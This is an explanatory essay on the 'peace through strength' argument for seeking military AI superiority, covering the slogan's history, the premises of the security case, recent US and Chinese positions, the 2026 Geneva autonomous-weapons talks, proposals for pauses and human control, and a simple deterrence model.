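# "Peace through strength" and military AI: the security case for superiority over arms control

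## What does "peace through strength" claim, and how is it applied to AI?

"Peace through strength" is both a slogan and a theory of deterrence. It holds that a state keeps the peace by having armed forces so strong that nobody wants to attack it. Military AI includes software that steers drones, sifts sensor data, proposes targets or breaks into an enemy's networks. Many officials and strategists believe a clear lead in military AI would deter a rival such as China, and that agreed limits or a halt would make war more likely. Advocates of arms control think the race for that lead is itself the danger.

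### The history of the phrase

The idea behind "peace through strength" is Roman. In the fourth-century military manual *De Re Militari*, Vegetius advised whoever desires peace to prepare for war. (The better-known *si vis pacem, para bellum* is a misquotation.) The English slogan is much more recent. Barry Popik's *Peace through strength*, a collection of dated early uses, lists it above an editorial in an Idaho newspaper in 1916 and in a report of a speech by Mussolini in April 1935. In November 1936 supporters of Neville Chamberlain, soon to be Britain's prime minister, launched a campaign for "Peace through strength and unity in our Empire". By February 1939, seven months before Britain went to war, Chamberlain was using the phrase to defend a huge rearmament programme. In the same sentence, he said Britain would "neglect no opportunity of breaking down suspicions and antagonisms" while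 it armed.

In autumn 1939, American isolationists used the slogan to argue for staying out of the war. The American Federation of Labor, the trade union body, adopted "peace through strength" that October in a programme that also called for strict neutrality. After the war, the slogan came to stand for alliance rather than neutrality. *"Peace Through Strength" Aim of Atlantic Powers* (1950), a news report in New Zealand's Gisborne Herald, applied it to NATO's members. A year later, in a statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1951), President Truman described the alliance's new joint command as a force "whose object is to maintain peace through strength" and added that no nation could find safety behind its own frontiers.

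Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, turned "peace through strength" into a party slogan, and the party spent about $5 million on television advertisements for it. Goldwater meant decisive victory in Vietnam, and he said that nowhere in the world was there a clearer road to peace through strength. The American Conservative's *When 'Peace Through Strength' Means 'War Is Peace'*, a critical history of the phrase, compares this with the answer of President Johnson, who preferred "peace through positive, persistent, active effort" while taking the country deeper into the same war.

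In *A Strategy for Peace in the '80s*, a televised campaign address, Reagan (1980) complained that the meaning of "peace through strength" had "become blurred through overuse". He restated the idea, saying that a state loses peace when its strength disappears or when an adversary merely believes that it is disappearing. The second condition, which he added, matters for deterrence. In office he combined a military build-up with treaty talks. Every Republican platform since 1980 has included the phrase.

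When Donald Trump revived the phrase "peace through strength" after the 2024 election, The Japan Times (2024) reported a dispute over whether he had a strategy or only a catchphrase. In March 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, took up the phrase, applying it to European rearmament, sanctions and a possible peacekeeping force in Ukraine. In June the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that the best way to deter states with advanced forces was to be ready and to show it. In the UK government's *PM's remarks on the Strategic Defence Review* (2025), he listed AI and drones among the things British forces would combine. In September Trump revived the Pentagon's old name, the Department of War, because, according to the White House's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), the name itself "ensures peace through strength".

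All those who call for "peace through strength" agree that weakness invites attack, but they disagree about how much strength is enough and what it is for. The American Conservative recalls a 1952 Pennsylvania newspaper poll in which an overwhelming majority preferred "peace through strength" both to war with Russia and to a settlement with concessions. Support fell by more than half once the question mentioned fighting small wars such as Korea. The Trump White House, the article adds, has used the phrase for both its peace efforts in Europe and continued war in the Middle East. The article concludes that the phrase may have little meaning at all, which goes too far, since its users share the belief that weakness invites attack.

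### Enough to defend, parity or superiority

A state can seek enough strength to defend itself, parity with its rival, or superiority over it. A small country has enough to defend itself against a large one if an invasion would fail or bring the invader unacceptable losses. Parity is rough equality, and superiority is a marked advantage that should let the state win a war. Two rivals can both be safe from invasion, and they can be equal, but only one can be superior, so a policy of superiority always requires the other side to accept a weaker position that the first state would refuse for itself.

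Politicians shift between these aims, sometimes within one speech. In a televised address in February 1986, Reagan said that the United States did not need as many tanks as the Soviet Union so long as it had sophisticated antitank weapons, which is an argument for having enough to defend (Reagan Library, 1986). He also lamented Soviet leads in aircraft, submarines and artillery, which is an argument for parity, and he wanted to regain "margins of safety", which hints at a goal beyond parity. Before the speech, a reporter asked the senior official briefing the press which side was superior. "It's a close call," he answered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Urges Public to Back Defense Buildup*. He said the Soviets were ahead in strategic systems and had the larger navy, while the Americans were ahead in major aircraft carriers. Officials hesitated to rank forces even when they could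 count the ships and missiles, and they are unlikely to find software easier to compare.

Trump's order states that the new name, "Department of War", shows a readiness to "fight and win wars", "not just to defend". The case for military AI that worries arms control advocates is likewise a case for superiority.

### The terms of the debate

Reagan defined deterrence in 1983 as making sure that an adversary who thinks of attacking concludes that the risks outweigh the gains, according to the Los Angeles Times' transcript of the speech, *Address on Defense and National Security*. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, an island might mine its beaches and hide anti-ship missiles in its hills. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens harm in return. A state might warn that it will bomb an invader's refineries, even if it cannot stop the invasion.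 The most severe form of punishment depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Britain's missile submarines provide one, since at least one is always at sea and would survive the loss of its base.

A *peer competitor* is a state strong enough to contest another's military power across most fields, as China is to the United States. *AI superiority* is a marked advantage over a rival in AI that a state's armed forces can actually use. A country has some AI superiority if its drones can still find their targets through jamming and its rival's cannot, but the best laboratory model gives it none if it has no way to put that model into a drone. Reagan made the same distinction in 1986 when he said that "blueprints alone don't deter aggression". An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks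 targets without further human action, such as a drone that circles over a battlefield and dives on any enemy radar that switches on.

Building up strength can also create a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. For example, if one state builds missile defences, its neighbour may fear that its own missiles would no longer get through and build more of them. *Arms-race stability* is the condition in which neither side has a strong reason to build up faster than the other, for instance because each already has more survivable missiles than it could need. *Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. It is missing when two rival air forces park their planes in the open, because whichever side bombs first can destroy the other's planes on the ground. Concrete shelters reduce that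 advantage. A *preventive war* is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, for instance once its rival finishes a new air-defence network.

*Arms control* means agreed limits on the development, possession or use of weapons, binding or not, such as a treaty that caps each side's missile launchers. A *technological ceasefire* is a mutual freeze on developing or fielding some class of AI capability, such as an agreement between two states not to field swarms of armed drones. *Unilateral restraint* is a limit that one state accepts whether or not its rivals do, as when an army forbids its drones to fire without a human order even though the enemy's drones can. *Verification* is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, for example by sending inspectors to count missiles in their silos. *Breakout* is leaving an agreement, or secretly violating it, to gain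 a lead before others can respond. For example, a state might hoard computer chips during a freeze and then train a military model in a few months. A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons, such as a hotline on which one commander can tell another that a drone has strayed over the border by accident.

### The security case in seven premises

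Written out as an argument, the case for AI superiority runs as follows.

1. AI will weigh heavily in military power. The UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) comes near to this for new technology in general: drones now kill more people in Ukraine than traditional artillery does, and whoever equips its forces quickest will have the advantage.
2. Superiority in AI deters a peer competitor, because a rival that expects to lose does not start the war.
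3. A state can win such a lead and keep it, in the field as well as in the laboratory.
4. Seeking the lead does not provoke more danger than it deters. The rival's fear and its counter-measures, up to a preventive war, weigh less than the attacks that never happen.
5. Nobody can check limits on military AI well enough, so limits would reward the party that cheats.
6. The moral costs of competing, among them the people whom hastily fielded weapons kill by mistake, are smaller than the moral costs of being coerced or defeated.
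7. No middle course does better, whether parity with a few hotlines or a build-up combined with selective treaties.

Therefore a state that faces a peer competitor should seek AI superiority, and should decline any limit or halt that stands in the way.

The argument for seeking AI superiority for the sake of peace requires four premises to be true together: AI matters militarily, a lead is attainable, the lead would deter adversaries, and pursuing it would not backfire. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The premises are surely not independent, and a policy can be worth trying at worse odds than that, but readers should be wary of finding the whole argument as plausible as each premise. The same caution applies to the argument for arms control, which also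 depends on several premises.

The case for declining limits rests mainly on the claim about cheating. But a strategist could believe that inspectors would catch cheats and still think that superiority keeps the peace better than a well-kept treaty. The claim about cheating is therefore best read as the main support for the last premise, that no middle course does better. That premise is the most vulnerable of the seven, because a single mixture of strength and agreement that did better would refute it.

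The moral premise also needs care because, as worded, it compares competing with defeat, and a state that competes may still be defeated. Let *C* be the moral cost of competing, *L* the moral cost of being coerced or defeated, *p* the chance of that outcome without competing and *q* the chance with it. On a simple weighing of consequences, competing is justified when *C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*. For example, if competing cut the chance of defeat from 10 percent to 6 percent (invented figures), its moral cost would have to be less than one twenty-fifth of the moral cost of defeat.

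Most of the premises can fail without taking the whole case for strength down with them.

| If this is false | A weaker conclusion that can survive |
|---|---|
| AI weighs heavily in military power | Keep strong forces, with AI as one purchase among many |
| AI superiority deters a peer | Avoid falling behind; value a lead as insurance in case war comes anyway |
| A lead can be won and kept | Keep pace with the rival, and perhaps bargain while any lead lasts |
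| Seeking a lead does not provoke more danger than it deters | Invest in denial and in defences that frighten the rival less |
| Limits cannot be checked well enough | Accept the limits that inspectors can check, and compete outside them |
| Competing costs less, morally, than coercion or defeat | Compete only within rules that the state sets for itself |
| No middle course does better | Build up and negotiate together |

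None of these fallback positions calls for disarmament. An opponent who refutes one premise has answered the demand for superiority but still has to argue over how much strength is enough.

### Bacevich's objection

The best-known objection to the slogan is that strength tempts a state to use force. Andrew Bacevich, a historian at Boston University and former professional soldier, argued in a 2010 essay that confidence in military power makes this temptation almost inevitable. "'Peace through strength' easily enough becomes 'peace through war,'" he wrote. In his account, by the 1950s the United States and Israel were using "peace" as a codeword for every adversary accepting permanent inferiority. Quick victories, Israel's in 1967 and America's over Iraq in 1991, then persuaded each that it had mastered war, and each went on to fight long wars that force could not settle. His later *How We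 Became Israel* (Harper's Magazine, 2012) argues that a nation that understands peace as harmony tends to use force as a last resort, while one that understands it as dominion uses force more freely.

Bacevich supports this with a count. A Cato Institute review of his book on American militarism reports that he found only six large American military actions abroad between 1945 and 1988, and "almost annual events" after the Berlin Wall fell. The reviewer names nine, from Panama to the Iraq War of 2003. The two lists may use different criteria, since the nine include Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign, but the rise is still steep. Its cause is harder to identify, because the Soviet collapse both gave the United States its supremacy and removed the one rival able to make intervention dangerous. None of the nine was a war against a peer, which a defender of superiority can take as a sign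 that it deters the rivals who matter most. Someone persuaded by Bacevich can answer that a state with a decisive lead over China would have a larger one over nearly every other country.

One of Bacevich's examples resembles present claims for military AI. In 2004 a senior army general told Congress that networked sensors, faster information and precision weapons would give American forces "decision superiority". Kabul and Baghdad had fallen quickly, but the wars went on for years. This is a second complaint, that superiority often fails to deliver what its owners expect, and it could be true even of a state that never sought a war. The complaint about temptation bears more directly on peace, and it widens the fourth premise to include the wars that the superior state may choose for itself as well as the rival's reaction. In a talk on the book, recorded in the Carnegie Council's *The New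 American Militarism*, Bacevich raised the possibility that permanent global superiority might conflict with American interests as well as American principles.

Defenders reply that strength makes force unnecessary. In 1986 Reagan answered "those who think strength provokes conflict" with a line from the humorist Will Rogers, who had never seen anyone insult Jack Dempsey, the heavyweight champion. That line addresses whether others will provoke a strong country, but Bacevich's fear is about whom the strong country might attack. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) addresses his concern more directly, claiming that the founders saw projecting strength as the way to ensure that "we would rarely need to use it". But the same fact sheet also advertises America's "readiness to wage war to secure its interests", which is close to what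 Bacevich criticized.

A better reply is that military strength may tempt leaders to fight but doesn't force them to. The Cato reviewer, though sympathetic to Bacevich, blames the wars of the 1990s mostly on politicians rather than on the existence of a powerful military. In June 2026 the British prime minister said that preparing for war is the best way to avoid it, which he called "the paradox of peace" (UK government, *PM speech announcing the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026). To show good faith, he cited the lessons of Iraq and his own decision to stay out of the war in Iran. His example shows that a country can rearm and still show restraint. But Bacevich thought the danger lay in superiority, and Britain is nowhere near superiority over its main rivals.

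## Who makes the case today, and which arms-control proposals does it oppose?

The United States, unlike Britain, can hope for superiority in AI, and its officials have stated that aim in a series of documents since January 2025. A looser group of company heads and writers supports it for its own reasons. The limits that others propose range from a halt in training advanced models to a principle about who gives the order to attack, and a sound argument against one may not work against another.

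### The American documents

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which commits the United States to "sustain and enhance" its global dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. That July, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which sets out how to carry out the policy. Most of the plan concerns industry, and calls for fewer regulations, more data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It also calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster and for stricter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips from China.

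In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the armed forces to become "AI-first" in everything from combat to paperwork (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future. In his view, America already leads in military use of AI. He wants to extend that lead by drawing on the country's computing power, companies and capital markets, and on two decades of data from military and intelligence operations that no other military could reproduce. Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it can move.

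| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Pair elite units with technology firms to find and test ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | Build AI agents that help commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Speed up simulations, to stay ahead of rivals that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
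| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" whose results officials can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million staff access to leading American models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to deploy AI agents quickly and securely in routine work |

Each project has one accountable leader, reports its progress every month and had six months to give a first demonstration. Hegseth also wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He accepts some danger from imperfect systems in exchange for speed. These measures address whether the United States can win and keep a lead much more than whether a lead prevents war. Hegseth mentions deterrence only once in the memorandum, in the line on Project Grant, and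 never argues that an AI lead would stop China from attacking anyone.

The 2026 National Defense Strategy, which the department released two weeks later, contains more of that argument. Its second priority, after defending the homeland, is to deter China through strength rather than confrontation. It relies on denial, with forces along the island chain from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. The strategy says the goal is to keep China from dominating the United States or its allies, not to dominate China. This is a more modest aim than the "military AI dominance" in Hegseth's memorandum. The two aims are compatible if an AI lead is only a means of holding the islands, but a Chinese planner who read both documents might prudently prepare for the more ambitious one.

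The State Department's strategic plan, also from January, contains the closest thing to an answer to Bacevich. Excerpts reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, define "peace through strength" as the might to repel any adversary together with "the restraint to only use force when necessary". The plan also withdraws American support from international conventions that erode the country's sovereignty. A government with that view of conventions will prefer an understanding with Beijing to a treaty at the United Nations, as the Trump administration did in November 2026.

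By September officials also had to answer people in their own country who wanted AI to slow down. On 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping arrived for a summit in Washington, the head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, Cameron Stanley, granted that any new technology carries risks but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, according to the news site MeriTalk. He said American companies were ahead and would stay ahead. He added that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, in a department where perhaps 80,000 had used any AI before. That is fast adoption, but the number of users is weak evidence about combat. "Disarmament" is also an imprecise word here, since the slowdown he rejected would affect future models and leave the Pentagon with the AI it already has.

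### Advocates outside government

The plainest case for lasting dominance comes from people who sell military software. Alexander Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that hard power now depends on software and that America's adversaries will not stop to debate whether AI weapons are a good idea. They conclude that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help their country build these weapons. Karp has also called for a new Manhattan Project to give the United States and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced battlefield AI, which would rule out parity with rivals or a treaty between equals.

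Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, usually appears beside Karp and Zamiska, and he too wants the United States to build autonomous weapons in huge numbers. But his stated goal is narrower than dominance. He wants allies such as Taiwan to be so well armed that invading them isn't worthwhile, and he has said that America should be the world's gun store instead of its policeman. This is deterrence by denial, which could succeed without a permanent American lead in everything. All three men stand to profit from the policies they recommend, which is a reason to check their claims about the threat but not to reject them.

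Other advocates want a democratic lead because they think it makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI far more capable than people could arrive within the decade and would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In his view, the United States would have to rush if it were only a couple of months ahead of China. With a lead of a couple of years, it could use some of that time to make its systems safe, and could then offer China a settlement from a position of strength. Karp wants to keep the lead rather than use it up in this way. The two would agree on nearly every budget request today, but they would disagree about what to do once the United States was far enough ahead to bargain.

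A third view is that America needs only to prevent a rival from becoming superior. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, made the general argument in *The Strategy of Denial* (2021), which urges the United States to stop China from dominating Asia without trying to dominate the region itself. For military AI, this means having enough capability for American and allied forces to defeat an invasion. Parity might be enough, since an island is easier to defend than to invade. Supporters of this view can accept limits on both sides that do not weaken the defence.

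### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once held a view close to Aschenbrenner's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he favoured an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage could be enough. As late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considered it unrealistic to stop AI or even slow it much, because authoritarian countries would carry on.

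On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk. The essay proposes three steps, the news agency ANI reported that month: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that China would gain from American restrictions.

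Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting the evaluators, and that does not by itself slow anything. The three steps are compatible with a democratic lead, because a company can slow down and remain ahead if its rivals slow down too. But the entente depended on scaling quickly, and he now asks the companies that would supply its AI to slow down. His change of position is awkward for people who want a lead as a route to safety, since their argument requires that the race leave time for safety work. Advocates of dominance never relied on having that time, so they can dismiss the essay more easily. Trump's reply about China has some force against the middle step, because America's lead would narrow if only American companies coordinated to slow down.

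### What Beijing and Moscow say they want

In a position paper on military AI submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, China's diplomats urged states not to use the technology to seek absolute military advantage. China's armed forces nevertheless expect AI to change warfare. The country's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" war as on the horizon, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. This makes the position paper poor evidence of what China would do with a lead, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since a state can build a weapon while asking everyone to give it up.

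China's official statements in 2026 are friendlier and less specific. In July a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was willing to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI, according to the state-run Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the September summit in Washington, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In November Xi asked for cooperation to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government could keep AI under human control and still develop it as fast as it liked, so those who want a slowdown gain nothing from these statements.

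Russia has been more consistent. In its papers for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it has maintained for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and its delegates did more than any other country's to prevent a new treaty. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters much the same after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026: "But whoever wins SI wins." ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.)

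### Limits on autonomous weapons: the Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Their review conference, held every five years, began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. An expert group had already agreed on elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

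Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reproduces a joint appeal in which campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to write a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, wanted to prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people directly. Such rules would still have let an army use an autonomous system against incoming missiles, but they were demanding because they would have covered weapons that several armies are now developing.

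The United States proposed instead that states spend five years discussing optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its later objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, a question the experts had left open before the conference. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

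About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany to the opponents. But it also lists European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as open to a new protocol, so its account of Europe is hard to rely on. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had sought wording everyone could accept. That affects how much blame each government deserves, but the practical result for treaty supporters was the same, because neither would accept a legal obligation.

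China's openness to a ban may not constrain it much. In earlier papers for these talks, its delegates defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself new behaviour. Few generals would want such a weapon. If China still uses that definition, it could sign a ban and keep all its drones.

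Supporters of a treaty can avoid the consensus rule by negotiating on their own, as a group of states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Some observers in Geneva suggested doing the same now. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations. But a treaty without the United States or Russia would bind mostly countries that are not leading the military AI race.

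### Human control: the understanding in Shenzhen

On 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed on a role for humans in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described that role in two different ways in one CNBC interview, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

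These are very different commitments. If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone may not choose its own target, but if they must take part only in launching a major operation, a president could order an invasion and let machines choose every target. Bessent's statement that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition" makes sense only on the weaker reading, because the stronger one would forbid weapons that both countries are developing. On 30 September Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, and he would have little need for such a command if every strike required a person's approval.

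According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out a week later. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI. Xi's reported words about keeping AI under human control are compatible with Bessent's account but don't amount to a rule about weapons. At present, the agreement rests on one participant's description of a conversation. American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the leaders' talks on human control that same week, while declining to accept a binding treaty on it.

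Agreement on AI in nuclear command is slightly firmer. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same wording in 1985. That statement alone places no limit on software, and Russia has not joined the 2024 pledge.

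A state can also write such rules for itself. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military as it adopts AI. Congress has passed neither. The bills would be a mild form of unilateral restraint, since they concern who is accountable for a weapon more than which weapons the country may own.

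### A pause in developing advanced models

The most far-reaching proposals would stop the training of new models. On 23 September, the day of Stanley's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI in the United States until safeguards are in place. He has also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause and to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a similar pause and ban in November, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, published an essay on the danger of losing control of such systems.

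Sanders's bill would bind only the United States, so "unilateral" describes it fairly. But his appeal to the two presidents is for an agreement with China, a mutual technological ceasefire that Stanley's phrase does not describe. Someone who thinks America is well ahead might welcome a mutual pause, since it would preserve the lead for as long as both sides complied. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that his country was leading "by a lot". If he is right, the objection to a mutual pause has to rest on the risk of cheating, or on the claim that stopping AI would be bad for America even if China stopped too.

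### A dialogue and an incident channel

At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

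Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. China's government protested, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead. Bessent saw no contradiction between the talks and the competition. He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

### Which objection applies to which proposal

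The security case includes four objections to limits: that they give away a lead, that nobody can detect cheating, that a rival could suddenly break out of them, and that they take useful weapons from the defender. Few proposals now under discussion are open to all four.

| Proposal | Objections that apply | Objections that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | The defender loses some useful weapons; cheating is hard to see; states outside the treaty gain | The loss of a lead in advanced models |
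| Human control of nuclear use | Outsiders cannot inspect the software | The loss of weapons, since each side keeps its whole arsenal |
| A pause in one country | The rival catches up | Cheating by a partner, since there is no partner |
| A mutual pause | Cheating and breakout | The loss of a lead, for as long as both comply |
| A dialogue and an incident channel | False reassurance; a rival that talks in order to gain time | The loss of a lead, cheating and breakout, since nobody has promised to limit anything |

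Trump has spoken as if one objection applied to every proposal, declaring that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI. In practice, his administration has been more selective. It accepted the channel and the dialogue, neither of which reduced American military power, and an unwritten principle about human involvement. It resisted binding rules on weapons and rejected a slowdown at home.

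The position on autonomous weapons is the hardest of these to defend. If Trump already believes that a human should take part in every major military action, he needs a reason not to put that in a treaty. He could say that a treaty would have to define "major", and that the definition might cover a single drone that has lost its radio link to jamming and must either choose a target or crash. He could add that Russia might sign the treaty and then ignore it. Both are serious objections to particular wordings, but not to writing down the narrow version that Bessent described, under which a human must approve the launch of a major operation, a decision that a president would presumably want to make himself.

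## How is AI superiority supposed to deter a rival?

Hegseth's memorandum does not explain how an AI lead would bring peace. AI can deter a would-be attacker only if it changes what the attacker can expect from attacking, and only if the attacker notices the change.

### When an attack pays

A government that is considering an invasion can compare what it expects from fighting with what it keeps by staying at peace. Let *p* be its chance of success, *V* the value of the prize, *C* the cost of the war and *S* the value of not attacking. An attack pays when

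*pV* − *C* > *S*

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) attributes similar reasoning to rational-choice theories of war, in which states fight as long as they expect to gain more from victory than they would lose by fighting.

Suppose that the attacker values victory (*V*) at 100, its losses from fighting (*C*) at 40 and the status quo (*S*) at 10. If its chance of success (*p*) is 60 percent, fighting is worth 60 − 40 = 20, which is more than 10, so it does better by attacking. If *p* is 40 percent, fighting is worth nothing, and it does better by keeping the status quo. Attacking is the better choice only when *p* is above (*S* + *C*) / *V*, which here is 50 percent. Deterrence by denial works by lowering *p*. Deterrence by punishment works by raising *C*, which would have to exceed 50 to deter an attacker with a 60 percent chance of success. A drone that sinks a troopship lowers *p*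 and raises *C*.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a defender may not need superiority. It only has to get *p* below the dividing line, and an island may be able to do that with weaker forces than the invader's. Rekstad, a Norwegian air force officer, recommends denial in *U.S., China and Russia* (2026) partly because he thinks the United States cannot realistically expect to overmatch China in the foreseeable future. Advocates of superiority can reply that a defender should want a wide margin because nobody knows the true value of *p*.

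They might also point to *V*. If China's leaders valued Taiwan at 150 instead of 100, an attack would be worthwhile even at a 40 percent chance of success (60 − 40 = 20), and the dividing line would fall to 33 percent. So the more a rival wants something, the harder it is to protect by denial. The line also falls if the rival puts a low value on waiting, for instance because it expects to be weaker later.

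### How AI could change the odds

An invasion fleet bound for Taiwan would have to cross about 80 miles of water at the narrowest point, and the defenders would first have to find the troop carriers. Software that combines satellite images, radar returns and radio intercepts could pick them out and pass their positions to a missile battery before they moved on. That would lower *p*. But an attacker can use the same software to find missile batteries. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that enemies will track them in real time (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

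AI can also help forces hide. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and his colleagues at the think tank RAND examine hiding against finding, quantity against quality, central against dispersed command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won*, they use the term "fog of war machines" for software that could direct swarms of decoys to mislead the enemy's sensors. An AI lead might therefore make forces in the strait easier or harder to find, depending on whether the leading side had mastered using AI for finding or for hiding.

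Faster decisions are another possible advantage. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), Annett, a researcher at the National Defense University in Washington, predicts that differences in the quality and speed of decisions will prove decisive. A commander in Taiwan with 200 missiles and 600 approaching vessels would want help choosing targets. But Annett presents no case in which this advantage was measured, and a fast decision is useless if jamming keeps the order from reaching the battery. Burdette and his colleagues recommend using AI to support "mission command", in which junior officers act on their commander's intent without waiting for orders.

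Large numbers of cheap drones may matter most for Taiwan. In the past, a side that made up for poorer weapons with greater numbers had to spend more overall. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers think AI could let such a side field the larger force for less money, partly because it could store robots for years and test them occasionally, as armies do with missiles.

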